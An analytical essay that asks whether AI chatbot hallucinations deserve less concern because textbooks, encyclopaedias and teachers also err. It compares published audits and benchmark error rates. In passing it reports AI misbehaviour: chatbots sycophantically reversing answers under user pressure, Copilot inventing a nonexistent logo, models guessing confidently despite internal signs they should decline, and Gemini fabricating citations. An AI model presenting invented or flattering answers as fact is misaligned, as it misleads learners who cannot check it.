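# AI hallucinations and errors in ordinary teaching materials: does the comparison justify lower concern?

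## The argument from errors in all teaching materials

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, which are AI systems that learn patterns from very large amounts of text and use them to produce new text. Many students use these chatbots to explain a topic or prepare for an exam. Occasionally a model hallucinates, meaning that it presents a false or invented statement as fact. People who worry about the effect on learners are often told that textbooks also contain mistakes, that teachers misspeak, and that good learners have always had to check what they read. This reply is at least partly right. How far it justifies lower concern depends on how often each source is wrong, how many of the errors learners catch, and what the chatbot replaces.

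### What a hallucination is and where it comes from

In November 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three chatbots what the letters PGGB stand for (*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, 2026). ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek's chatbot gave "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers were wrong, and none of the chatbots replied that it didn't know or asked for more context.

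The word covers errors of quite different kinds. The PGGB answers are invented facts. In other cases the question itself contains everything the model needs and the answer is still wrong, which is closer to faulty reasoning. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK" and got 2 or 3 each time. (There is one. DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers, spells the word and counts correctly.)

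Other errors come straight from a source. *New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025) describes how Google's AI search summaries cited an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers as if it were true. Models can also repeat popular misconceptions from their training text, and *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) concludes from this that a wrong answer need not be a random guess.

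The difference affects how easily a student can catch the error. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports that a widely used chatbot gave three different titles for Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation, all wrong. The changing answers would have warned a student who asked more than once. But a model may repeat a misconception it learned from the web in the same form every time, and a student who checks the web may find it there too.

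Models start to invent things in the first stage of training, when they learn to predict the next word in a huge body of text. Spelling and grammar follow regular patterns, so a model masters them, but no pattern in the language reveals a stranger's birthday. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, the share of such facts a model gets wrong after this stage is at least roughly the share that appears exactly once in its training text. If a fifth of birthdays appear exactly once, we should expect the model to get about a fifth or more of them wrong, even if every sentence in the training text is true.

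Later training removes many of these errors. But most of the tests that developers use to compare models give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can only raise a model's score. OpenAI shows the effect with two of its own models on a set of short factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, declined 1% of the questions and got 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer GPT-5-thinking-mini declined 52% and got 22% right and 26% wrong, so it ranks below o4-mini on accuracy.

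A confident answer may also hide evidence that the model should have declined. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, examined ten fairly small models and found internal signals, which a student would not see, that distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions much better than chance. On average, the models still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions.

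### The argument and the people who make it

Written out in steps, the reply to the worriers is this:

1. Every source that people learn from contains errors.
2. Learners cope with those errors by comparing sources and by testing claims.
3. Learners can do the same with what a chatbot tells them.
4. So errors in AI output deserve less concern than critics give them.

A long exchange among programmers on an online forum contains both the argument and most of the objections to it. The programmers were responding to the launch of study mode, a ChatGPT setting, on 29 July 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025) described it as a way to work through problems step by step instead of just getting an answer. OpenAI also accepted in advance "some inconsistent behavior and mistakes across conversations" while it learned from students' feedback.

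One enthusiast on the forum recalled that teaching oneself something online used to mean sorting through wrong, outdated or unfriendly pages. This commenter wrote that nobody should take the chatbot at its word, but that checking is part of learning and lazy students would do no better with a traditional textbook. Another commenter remembered a science teacher who regularly misspoke in class, and mathematics textbooks whose published corrections went well beyond typos to include missing premises in theorems and missing cases in proofs. On this view, a student should watch an AI teacher just as closely as a human one.

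Critics asked how someone who does not know the material would spot the mistake. Defenders answered that a false belief will eventually conflict with something else the student learns. That is plausible for mathematics, where results build on one another, and for programming, where code either runs or fails. The commenter who proposed this answer conceded that history is different. Someone can remember a wrong date for decades without learning anything that contradicts it.

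Others complained that a chatbot changes its answer whenever the user challenges it, whether or not it was right, which would make a follow-up question worthless as a check. When some participants tested this, ChatGPT kept answering that 1 + 1 = 2 even though they repeatedly insisted on 3, and it did not accept Paris as the capital of Germany. Another user had a worse experience with Microsoft's Copilot, which answered that the search engine DuckDuckGo does not change its logo to match certain searches, though this user says it does. When the user objected, Copilot reversed its answer at once and gave as an example a cat logo that does not exist.

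These are single conversations with 2025 products, so we can't estimate rates from them, but they are consistent with each other. One chatbot kept its answer when challenged on facts that are common in its training text, while the other changed its answer on an obscure detail. If that pattern holds generally, challenging a chatbot is least reliable on obscure details, where a novice most needs a second opinion.

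*Prompts vs. Principles* (2025), a critique of study mode on the education researcher Punya Mishra's website, suggests that the product's design may add to the problem. Study mode's instructions call for a warm and patient manner, and chatbots already tend to agree with the user, a tendency known as sycophancy. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) links this tendency to training on human ratings, because raters prefer answers that agree with them.

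*About this essay*, a page on Michael Rowe's website about AI tutors, makes a more careful version of the argument. Like the forum's version, it starts with outdated textbooks that teach the wrong model of the atom and teachers who make calculation mistakes. It then adds that students seldom face these errors alone. Later lessons and exams can reveal misconceptions, and a teacher who can see which errors recur can address them in class. This improves on the forum's version, which assumes a vigilant student working alone, but it relies on teachers seeing what the chatbot told their students, which they often will not.

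Elsewhere, users have to do the checking. In Axios' *Why AI is still making things up* (2025), Tim Sanders, an executive at the software marketplace G2 and a Harvard Business School fellow, advises people to "trust, but verify". Anthropic, which makes Claude, tells users to review the sources that Claude cites when it searches the web. This advice is sensible, but it isn't evidence that people follow it or that those who do will find the errors.

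Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in May 2025 and compared models directly with people. Answering a question at a company developer event, he said that "it really depends on how you measure it", but that he suspected models probably hallucinate less than humans, though "in more surprising ways". Business Today's *Anthropic CEO says AI hallucinates less than humans now* (2025) reports the remarks and credits the technology site TechCrunch.

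That is a suspicion from the head of a firm that sells the models, and the quoted answer includes no measurement. Its last few words also complicate the comparison. Some surprising errors are absurd and easy to catch, but a surprising error in the middle of an otherwise expert answer is much harder to catch, because people have learned to judge a speaker partly by how the rest of the talk sounds. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* makes the same distinction between obvious hallucinations, which users catch, and plausible citations and mostly correct summaries, which they miss. Models could therefore make fewer errors than people and still leave more of them uncaught.

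### Three conclusions that need different evidence

At a minimum, the argument could establish that perfection is the wrong standard. One textbook's list of errata is enough to show this, and few critics would deny it. But abandoning that standard does not necessarily reduce concern. *Stop Complaining AI Isn't Perfect*, a post on Mark McNeilly's blog, describes a professor who feared that AI-written student papers had become hard to recognise. A fellow panellist dismissed the fear, saying that AI would never write like Shakespeare. McNeilly argues that the panellist should have compared AI with an average human writer. That comparison makes the professor's concern look more serious, because AI can pass for a student without writing nearly as well as Shakespeare.

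A stronger claim is that AI is no worse than the alternatives. Amodei made this claim without giving error counts. Supporting it requires counting the errors in each source, not just showing that both have them. The counts should cover material of similar difficulty and use the same unit, because one wrong sentence per hundred sentences is a very different error rate from one wrong answer per hundred answers when each answer runs to twenty sentences. The comparison also requires knowing how many of the errors learners notice in each source, which most of the forum's disagreement was about.

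The comparison also depends on what the student would use instead of AI. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, proposes in *The Best Available Human Standard* asking whether the best AI available at a given moment and place would do a better job than the best available human. That standard favors AI when a student has no tutor and no one else to ask, though even then a confident false belief can be worse than an acknowledged gap. A student who uses AI instead of a good textbook gives up a fixed text that an author and usually an editor have reviewed. Web search turns up many wrong pages, as the forum's enthusiast complained, but it also shows who published each one. A human tutor makes mistakes too, but may know what the student got wrong last week.

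So the same chatbot, with the same error rate, can make things better for one student and worse for another. *Research companion notes* (2026), also from Rowe's website, warns that the baseline itself gets worse if an AI tutor replaces better options such as textbook reading, study with peers or time with a supervisor. A survey of what students had available before they adopted a chatbot would miss this.

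The argument's practical conclusion is that developers and schools can reasonably put less effort into addressing AI errors. This would not follow even if AI were no more error-prone than textbooks, since a school that found its textbooks and its chatbot equally misleading might well want to improve both. The effort a measure deserves depends on how much harm it would prevent and what it would cost, and a comparison of error rates provides neither figure.

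An experiment by Kalai and colleagues illustrates the trade-off between giving more right answers and giving fewer wrong ones. They had four leading models answer each of 4,326 factual questions twice, and withheld the answer whenever the model judged its two attempts inconsistent. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, right answers fell from 71% to 61% of the questions, while the published scores imply that wrong answers fell from 28% to 9%. A developer who looks only at accuracy would reject this method, but a teacher might gladly accept it. Whether textbooks also contain errors has little bearing on that choice.

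### Counting the errors that remain

A simple formula keeps the quantities in this dispute apart:

> errors left with the learner = claims read × error rate × (1 − detection rate)

The error rate is the share of claims that are wrong, and the detection rate is the share of wrong claims that the learner notices. Suppose, using invented figures, that a student reads 3,000 factual claims over a course and that 1% of them, or 30, are wrong. A student who notices half of these errors misses 15, while one who notices 15%, close to the rate for learners in one experiment, misses about 25.

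The two students used equally accurate sources. The less watchful student would end up with only 15 errors if the error rate dropped from 1% to about 0.6%. A chatbot could therefore be much more accurate than a textbook and leave a student no better off, if its errors are harder to notice. Conversely, a source with a high error rate does limited damage if most of its errors are obvious. If chatbots lead students to read twice as much, the students will pick up twice as many errors, but also twice as much correct information.

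The terms are not independent, either. Axios suggests that people may stop checking once AI is right often enough. In the invented example, if the error rate halves to 0.5% but the student's detection rate falls from 50% to zero, 15 errors still go undetected.

Each remaining error must then be weighted by the harm it does. Kalai and colleagues observe that overstating how much an elevator can carry is worse than making up an acronym or making a small mistake in helping a student study. Harm varies widely within education too. A nursing student who learns one wrong dose may be worse off than a history student who learns twenty wrong dates. Since detection probably varies with the kind of error, the remaining errors should be estimated separately for each kind, multiplied by their harm, and then added up.

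Even so, the formula leaves out three things. It counts a noticed error as harmless, although a student who distrusts a statement may never find the right one. It also omits false alarms, in which a learner rejects a correct statement. Someone who disbelieves everything has a perfect detection rate but learns nothing. Finally, it adds errors up as if each did its damage independently, although a wrong definition in the first week can lead a student to misunderstand many correct lessons after it. *Research companion notes* raises this concern about a similar cost formula, since harm might grow faster than the number of exchanges if the effects compound over a whole programme of study.

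## Audits of textbooks, encyclopaedias and teachers

Auditors find many errors in textbooks, encyclopaedias and lessons. But comparing these sources with chatbots requires error rates, and most auditors list the errors they find without counting the correct statements, so a long list may mean that a book is inaccurate or only that it is long.

### Twelve science textbooks

In 1998 the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, worried about errors in school textbooks, gave the physicist John Hubisz of North Carolina State University a grant to review science books for American middle schools (ages about 11 to 14). Hubisz concentrated on the 12 most popular physical science books. Galley (2001), in *Middle School Science Texts Full of Errors, Review Finds*, reported that an estimated 80% of middle-school students used them.

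*Middle-School Texts Don't Make the Grade* (Hubisz, 2003) describes a review team of six members of a physics teachers' committee, a concerned parent, and a recent graduate student who had gone into teaching. At least two reviewers read each of the major books. The study took two and a half years, according to Wong's *Science Textbooks Fail Students*. The reviewers recorded every error except typos and produced more than 500 pages of notes, which Hubisz cut to a report of about 100 pages. They judged none of the 12 books acceptable, but their criteria also included readability and teaching quality.

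Newspapers' favourite error was a photograph of the singer Linda Ronstadt captioned as a silicon crystal. Hubisz told Galley that this was merely a production error. A student would be very unlikely to believe it.

Other errors were more serious. Hubisz's *Review of Middle School Physical Science Texts* quotes the version of Newton's first law in Addison-Wesley's *Science Insights*, in which a moving object stays "in motion unless acted upon by an outside force". This omits the words "at constant velocity", so a student could conclude that a car needs no force to slow from 100 to 50 km/h, because it is still in motion. The reviewers called this a very serious error because students would memorise it for life.

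The same book teaches that gravity on the Moon is one-sixth of the Earth's because the Moon has one-sixth of the Earth's mass. The Moon has about 1/80 of the Earth's mass. Its surface gravity is still close to one-sixth of the Earth's because surface gravity is proportional to mass divided by the square of the radius, and the Moon's radius is a little over a quarter of the Earth's. A student who looks up the Moon's gravity will therefore find the book's figure confirmed and may assume that the explanation is also right.

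Some errors would be much easier to expose. *Science Links*, from another publisher, states that elephants' calls are at about 400 Hz and that humans can't hear them. One reviewer pointed out that 47 notes on his piano are lower than that.

The auditors made mistakes too. Hubisz's 2003 article lists as an error one book's statement that the primary pigment colours are yellow, magenta and cyan. Those are the colours printers mix to make the others, and the original report seems to object only that the book's notes for teachers implied the primaries were red, yellow and blue. The reviewers also corrected a book for giving Newton's birth year as 1642, which is right by the calendar England used at the time, though it is 1643 by the modern one.

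The lists of errors also include matters of taste. In *Choosing Middle School Science Textbooks*, a follow-up on five textbook series in North Carolina, Hubisz (2003) found a false statement in one of them, that on Earth "your mass and weight are the same". But he also faulted a book for showing an apple on a digital scale, because he thinks students should start with instruments whose workings they can see. That may be good advice, but the picture is not a factual error.

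### From a list of errors to a rate

Hubisz's report allows a rough estimate of the error rate in two of the books. In the first 100 pages of one of them, Glencoe's *Science Interactions*, the reviewers counted almost 20 errors in the figures alone, or about one for every five pages. They counted more than 30 others in the rest of the volume. If the volume ends near page 624, the highest page number they mention, that is about one error in a figure for every 12 pages. This was the book the reviewers would have chosen if forced to pick one.

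For *Science Insights*, the reviewers printed a page-by-page list of "major errors and omissions". It has 45 entries and runs to page 573, or about one entry for every 13 pages. Some entries are complaints about missing topics or loose wording rather than false statements, but the reviewers also left out eight further pages of lesser errors.

To compare this with a chatbot, we would also need to know how many statements are on a page, which the reviewers did not count. If a page has 20 checkable statements, one major error in 13 pages is one in 260 statements, or about 0.4%. With 10 statements to a page, it would be about 0.8%. So the reviewers could be right that the book was "unacceptably full of errors" even if more than 99% of its statements were true, a level of accuracy that a chatbot developer would probably call a success.

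These rates apply to two books from the 1990s, and the reviewers found large differences between books. They thought Addison-Wesley's own sixth-grade textbook was quite good, with very few serious errors, and Hubisz describes most college textbooks as highly accurate. Schwartz (2003), in *More Than Texts Need Reform in Middle Schools*, agreed that a random page of a random book usually contained several mistakes. But she asked whether Hubisz had checked for signs of improvement since 2000, when California took steps to get better textbooks.

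### Psychology textbooks and the choice of topic

*Failing Grade* (Cassidy, Dimova and colleagues, 2019) examined how 30 introductory psychology textbooks, including the best-sellers in the United States and Canada, present a single concept, statistical significance. Of the 28 books that defined or explained it, 25 (89%) got it wrong. Three of the researchers, all of whom had taught the subject, coded every passage independently and then met to settle their disagreements.

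Psychologists usually call a result statistically significant when data at least as extreme as those observed would turn up less than 5% of the time if there were no real effect. Most of the textbooks instead told students that a significant result has less than a 5% probability of being due to chance. Suppose that researchers test 1,000 ideas, that 100 of them are true, and that a study of a true idea gives a significant result 80% of the time. The true ideas will produce 80 significant results, and the 900 false ones will produce 45 (5% of 900). So 45 of the 125 significant results, or 36%, are due to chance, while a student who had learned the textbook definition would expect less than 5%.

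This is a false concept rather than a misprint, and students who go on to read research will use it repeatedly. Of the 28 explanations, 24 contain the same mistake. Cassidy and colleagues suggest that the textbook authors may have drawn on similar sources, in which case a student who compared two textbooks would probably find that they agreed.

But 89% is the share of books that get one notoriously difficult idea wrong, so it doesn't measure how many of their statements are false. The researchers chose the idea because psychologists have misunderstood it for decades. A similar audit of how the same books define a neuron might find no errors.

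Other audits of psychology textbooks select their topics in the same way. Ferguson, Brown and Torres (2018), in *Education or Indoctrination?*, found numerous errors in how 24 leading books covered controversial topics and scientific urban legends, such as the story that dozens of witnesses watched the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York and did nothing. *Psychology textbooks still misrepresent famous experiments and controversial debates* (Dolan, 2026) describes a later study in which Brown and Ferguson compared 16 textbooks available in 2018 with 18 from 2023. To choose topics, Brown and Ferguson asked 393 psychology professors which areas textbooks cover badly. Only 34 replied, and their answers yielded 11 topics. Two raters then scored each book's coverage from 1 (topic absent) to 4 (completely unbiased).

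The newer books did better on the Genovese case and video game violence, but worse on corporal punishment and brain plasticity. Many publishers had dropped a troublesome topic, which removes errors but also means that a student who meets the myth elsewhere won't have read the correction. Brown named relying on two professors' judgement as the study's biggest limitation. This limitation matters most for ongoing controversies, where the raters had to judge the strength of the evidence on each side before they could call a book biased.

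One audit collected the data needed to calculate errors per page, although only for one topic. The dataset *Introductory Psychology Textbooks' Coverage of Intelligence Research* lists the number of pages on intelligence in each of 29 textbooks and the specific passages that the researchers judged inaccurate or questionable.

### Wikipedia and Britannica

Encyclopaedias are easier to compare because two of them will usually have an entry on the same subject. In December 2005 the journal *Nature* published a comparison of science entries from Wikipedia and the website of *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. It had sent 50 pairs of entries to experts on each subject without telling them which entry came from which encyclopaedia. The 42 usable reviews listed 162 factual errors, omissions or misleading statements in Wikipedia and 123 in Britannica, or about 3.9 and 2.9 per entry. Each encyclopaedia also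 had four serious errors, such as a misinterpretation of an important concept, or about one for every ten entries.

The totals give a trivial slip the same weight as a substantial one. The historian Michael Gordin found 19 errors in Wikipedia's entry on the chemist Dmitri Mendeleev and 8 in Britannica's. One error was calling Mendeleev the 14th child in his family instead of the 13th. Another was a wrong account of how his work related to John Dalton's, an error that would matter much more to a chemistry student.

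Britannica's publisher demanded that Nature retract its comparison of the encyclopaedia with Wikipedia. In *Fatally Flawed* (2006), Britannica's editors complained that one reviewer had received only the 350-word introduction to a 6,000-word article on lipids and had then reported omissions that the rest of the article covered. They wrote that Nature had made another entry by combining passages from two articles and adding text of its own. They also objected that Nature had not checked its reviewers' claims; one reviewer had marked the correct spelling of the Italian town Crotone as an error. Even on Nature's figures, Wikipedia had about a third more inaccuracies than Britannica, which the editors thought hardly justified a headline that Wikipedia "comes close".

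Nature (2006) refused to retract its comparison of Wikipedia and Britannica. Its editors agreed that they had not verified the reviewers' criticisms and that some might be wrong. But they argued that reviewers who did not know which encyclopaedia they were reading would make such mistakes about both alike, and that they had used excerpts from both. They also noted that Britannica had disputed fewer than half of the reviewers' points.

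The reply is a good defence of the comparison, with one gap. Blind review can't correct for unequal editing, so if Nature shortened Britannica's entries more often or more severely, it would have inflated Britannica's omissions. The reply is a weaker defence of the absolute numbers, which matter more for a comparison with chatbots. Even there, the dispute leaves a useful minimum. If Britannica was right about every point it contested, more than half of the 123 inaccuracies remain, which is at least 62, or about 1.5 per entry. (Wikipedia's entries were also longer on average, so a count per word would be kinder to it than a count per entry.)

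The reviewer's strictness may also have affected the error counts. *Nature's Wikipedia and Encyclopedia Britannica Analysis*, a blog post, reports that subjects with many errors in one encyclopaedia tended to have many in the other (a correlation of 0.574). This may be because some subjects are harder to write about, or because the same expert reviewed both entries on a subject and a strict expert would find more errors in both. Two audits by different people could therefore give different error rates for equally accurate sources.

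Both encyclopaedias corrected some of the entries after the study, and Wikipedia has changed a great deal since 2005. The figures are best read as evidence that a respected reference work with paid editors and expert contributors can contain more than one inaccuracy per article. Michael Twidale, an information scientist whom Nature interviewed, said the study showed that print encyclopaedias fall short of the gold standard people often take them to be.

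### Using language models to audit textbooks

Language models may make it easier to count a textbook's correct statements as well as its errors, because they can work through the book claim by claim. In one informal trial, a reader of *Themes in Indian History*, India's official history textbook for Class 12, had Google's Gemini extract claims from each page, search for evidence online and judge whether the evidence supported them. Usage limits stopped the trial after 45 claims from about a dozen pages.

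The audit found about half a dozen doubtful claims in the book. The clearest was that people at an ancient settlement would have thrown away only broken or useless objects. People who migrate also leave useful things behind, and archaeologists find intact objects in ritual deposits. The audit also flagged the book's statement that the archaeologist Mortimer Wheeler became head of the Archaeological Survey of India in 1944. Gemini's sources gave 1940, but the book's date is correct.

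The error rate is about 2% (1 in 45) if we count only the clearest error, and about 13% if we count all six or so doubtful claims. The sample is far too small to establish either figure, and the correct count depends on how many of the doubtful claims a historian would confirm as errors.

Gemini also invented two of the publications it cited as evidence. The argument for using it anyway is that a human checker can dismiss a false flag quickly, while a true one may lead to a correction in a book that millions of students read. This is a reasonable argument for using it to improve the book, but not to measure an error rate, because false flags raise the measured rate and missed errors lower it.

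Missed errors may be the larger problem. In *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*, Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara (2026) used newspaper corrections to identify the kinds of factual error people make, then planted realistic examples in test passages. They scored how well models picked out the incorrect words using F1, which is high only if a model finds most of the errors and flags few correct words. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 52%, where 100% is perfect. The errors included wrong units and wrongly converted Japanese characters, which tests built around AI hallucinations tend to leave out. Newer models may do better, and textbook errors may be easier or harder to find than these. But anyone who publishes an error rate from an automated audit should first test the model on a book whose errors are known.

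### Teachers

There is no general error rate for teachers. To measure one, researchers would have to record a large and varied sample of lessons, count the factual statements in them and have experts judge each one. The studies that come closest record lessons but score their overall quality instead of counting errors.

Hill, Litke and Lynch (2020), in *Learning Lessons from Instruction*, the largest of the classroom studies considered here, analysed videos of 1,735 mathematics lessons by 329 fourth- and fifth-grade teachers in five American urban school districts. They found that typical lessons contain "few mathematical errors", but that the mathematics in the lowest-quality lessons was thin and often confusing. They also cite an earlier study by Weiss and colleagues, whose observers rated the accuracy of lesson content 3.73 out of 5 on average. Hill and colleagues describe that score as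 generally strong but not ideal.

A score of 3.73 out of 5 can't be converted into a percentage of true statements or a number of errors per lesson. The instrument that Hill and colleagues used has a similar limitation. According to training slides from Harvard, its section on errors covers mathematical mistakes, imprecise language and unclear explanations. Raters record an error even when the teacher took it from the curriculum materials. That makes sense for judging what students heard, but adding teachers' errors from one study to textbook errors from another could count some of them twice.

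These results also come from elementary mathematics, where much of the teaching covers procedures with definite answers. On harder material, teachers can do much worse. Cassidy and colleagues cite a 2002 study by Haller and Krauss, in which 80% of methodology instructors made at least one error when identifying the meaning of a p value, the number used to judge statistical significance. Every psychology student in the study also made at least one error. This was a written test on an idea well known to be confusing, so it doesn't measure how often the instructors said something false in class. But it suggests that many of them could not have corrected the definition in their students' textbook.

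No More Marking's *Maybe LLM tutors might be able to work*, a post from an organisation that assesses students' writing, says that we don't have reliable figures on how often teachers make basic errors. It speculates that the average teacher might make one for every thousand things they say, and calls the idea "not insane". No study described here would contradict that guess, or a rate ten times higher or lower.

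### Whether a second edition removes the errors

The same organisation takes a much more favourable view of textbooks. No More Marking's *Can LLMs be personal tutors?* accepts that people make many mistakes but argues that a chatbot producing practice questions should not be compared with a person. Once someone has written a good set of questions, several others can proofread it, and a printer can then make any number of exact copies. A chatbot writes something new for each student, so nobody can proofread it in advance. The piece concludes that a modern textbook in its second edition probably has "vanishingly few errors".

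The reasoning is sound, but the evidence for the conclusion is one textbook in which the writer and several colleagues and students have never spotted an error. The book could still contain errors that these careful readers missed, just as instructors kept assigning best-selling psychology textbooks that contained a wrong definition.

When publishers told Hubisz's reviewers that a new printing or edition had dealt with the errors, the reviewers checked and found "some corrections and often more errors". One example is the Ronstadt photograph. Duke Chronicle's *Professor* (2001) identifies the book as the 1997 edition of Prentice-Hall's *Exploring Physical Science*. According to Hubisz, the caption in a previous edition had called her a vacuum triode, an old electronic component. So someone had revised the caption, presumably to update the electronics, without noticing that the photograph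 showed a singer.

*Integrated Science*, a North Carolina series, has a similar history. Its 1990 edition had a mirror-image photograph of the Cape Hatteras lighthouse on a cover. The 1995 edition corrected it, but the 2000 edition reversed it again. A diagram in the 1995 edition put ultraviolet light next to red and infrared next to violet, which is backwards. For the 2000 edition, the publisher redrew the waves but left the colours in the wrong order.

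Hubisz blames the way publishers make these books. Several people whose names appeared in them told his team they were not really authors, and some did not know they were listed. He thinks college textbooks are more accurate because they have real authors, whose colleagues promptly report mistakes in new editions. Stephen Driesler of the Association of American Publishers told Galley that a team brings broader expertise than any single author could, which may be true but doesn't explain how the lighthouse came to be reversed twice.

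The second edition of a college textbook may well have very few misprints or wrong answers to exercises if its author is attentive and its readers complain, since any student who works through a problem can discover that the printed answer is wrong. Revision is much less likely to correct a false idea that the author, the proofreaders and most teachers share, because none of them will think to report it. No More Marking's claim is therefore most believable for banks of mathematics questions, and least believable for chapters that explain concepts teachers tend to get wrong.

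## How often language models are wrong, in tests and in tutoring

Published error rates for language models range from about one in 700 to about one in two, mostly because researchers asked different questions and counted errors differently. Some counted wrong answers to expert questions, some counted false claims within a reply, and others counted conversations with at least one chatbot mistake.

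### Hard test questions

The testing firm Artificial Analysis publishes AA-Omniscience, a test of 6,000 short factual questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). An AI system wrote the questions from authoritative sources, and the team tried to keep only those that an expert would know and other people would not. One question is how much heat a ton of coal coke gives off, to one decimal place. Models must answer from memory, without web search, and are instructed to answer only if they are confident. A separate model then grades each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.

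Two of the resulting scores are easy to confuse:

> accuracy = correct answers ÷ all questions
>
> hallucination rate = incorrect answers ÷ all questions without a fully correct answer

The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't have the right one, not how often it is wrong overall. Suppose a model has an accuracy of 57% and a hallucination rate of 86%. It fails to answer 43% of the questions correctly and gives a wrong answer to 86% of those. Its overall error rate is therefore 0.43 × 0.86, or about 37%, which is less than half its hallucination rate.

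In November 2025, Jackson and colleagues reported that OpenAI's GPT-5, at a high reasoning setting, answered 39% of the questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 81% of the rest (its hallucination rate), or about 49% of all the questions. Claude 4.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, answered only 16% correctly, but its hallucination rate was 26%, so it gave wrong answers to about 22% of all the questions.

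Excluding partial answers, about 56% of GPT-5's answers were wrong and about 58% of Haiku's. Haiku's hallucination rate was about a third of GPT-5's because it declined far more questions. That spared its users many errors, but a student who did get an answer from Haiku had no more reason to trust it than one from GPT-5.

The best models have since become much better at this. The October revision of the test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), drops questions that most models had learned to answer, so scores tend to be lower than on the original. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%. Its net score, the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect, is 46, so it gets 22% of the questions wrong.

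Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 on 48. Carbon's net score and its 11% hallucination rate imply that it answers about 59% of the questions correctly and about 5% incorrectly. About one in 14 of its answers is therefore wrong, compared with roughly one in four of Fable's. Fable answers more questions correctly, but a student who can't check the answers might be better off with Carbon.

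Even 5% probably overstates what a school pupil would meet, because the testers chose questions for their difficulty. If a model gets 100 of 10,000 ordinary questions wrong, its error rate is 1%. If the testers then throw out 9,500 questions that it reliably gets right, the remaining 500 still contain all 100 errors, and the error rate rises to 20% even though the model hasn't changed. A pupil's question about why ice floats is the kind that the testers would have thrown out. Chatbots can also search the web, which the testers don't allow.

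The test is easier than real use in two ways, though. Few students give a chatbot the test's instruction to answer only if it is confident. Each test answer is also a single name, date or number, while an explanation of photosynthesis contains many claims, any of which could be wrong. These differences may matter more for a university student with specialised questions than for a 12-year-old.

### Ordinary ChatGPT conversations

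When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it published error rates for real ChatGPT traffic with web browsing on. It measured the share of claims that were incorrect and the share of responses with at least one major incorrect claim.

| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major incorrect claim | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| GPT-5 main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
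| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

GPT-5 thinking reasons before it answers, while GPT-5 main replies faster. Students who used GPT-5 main would have read about twice as many wrong claims per hundred as those who used GPT-5 thinking, even though both versions were called GPT-5.

The last column lets us estimate how many errors a reader meets. If an average GPT-5 thinking response contains 7.2 correct claims, and these make up 95.5% of its claims, then the model makes about one incorrect claim in every three responses. Only about one response in 21 had a major error, so most of the incorrect claims must have been minor. GPT-4o made about one incorrect claim per response.

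OpenAI's later figures for GPT-5 thinking are very different from the August figures. The news site Aigazine, citing OpenAI's document on GPT-5.2, reports that 1.1% of GPT-5 thinking's claims were incorrect and 7.3% of its responses had at least one major error, compared with 4.5% and 4.8% in August. For GPT-5.2, the figures were 0.8% and 5.8%.

The share of wrong claims fell to a quarter of its earlier value, while the share of responses with a major error rose by half. A change in the model could hardly have caused both, so OpenAI must have changed the prompts, the grading or the way it divides a response into claims. We therefore can't subtract 0.8% from 4.5% and treat the difference as progress. Within the later comparison, GPT-5.2 was better than GPT-5, but GPT-5.1 (1.5% and 8.8%) was worse than both, so a student whose chatbot updates automatically can't assume that each update reduces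 errors.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) reports other measures of factual errors. Researchers had the new model rewrite the last reply in past ChatGPT conversations, then used an automated judge to look for misbehaviour. They describe the overall rate of fabricated facts as "very low", but note that the judge is less precise for this category than for others. Fabricated facts are a narrower category than incorrect claims, which can also come from misreading a web page. On conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the new models, made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5.

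The models that most people use in everyday chats improved more the next month. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports that a revised GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant, which it replaced. The reduction was about this size on each of three sets of prompts: fact-heavy conversations, conversations in which users had reported an error, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna cut errors by more than 60% on the medical, legal and financial questions but by about 30% on the other two sets.

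OpenAI chose these prompts because models are likely to get them wrong, and it warns that the results do not represent ordinary use. Taking 60% off the 0.8% for GPT-5.2 would be a mistake, because this comparison used a different older model and easy conversations may have few errors to remove. The 2026 results are good evidence that ChatGPT has become more accurate, but they don't provide a new everyday rate to replace the 2025 rates.

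There are two further reasons to be cautious about applying these figures to education. ChatGPT traffic includes recipes, travel plans and office work, and OpenAI doesn't report a separate rate for students' questions. In the August 2026 tests, another language model with web access checked the claims for errors. If most web pages repeat a misconception, such as the wrong definition of statistical significance that 25 psychology textbooks gave, that model may well mark it as correct.

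### The LearnLM trial in UK schools

The lowest error rate comes from a mathematics tutor that worked under close supervision. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (Google's LearnLM team and Eedi, 2025) reports a seven-week trial in May and June 2025 with 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five UK secondary schools. LearnLM is a version of Gemini that Google trained further for teaching, and Eedi runs a mathematics website that the students already used in class for an hour a week.

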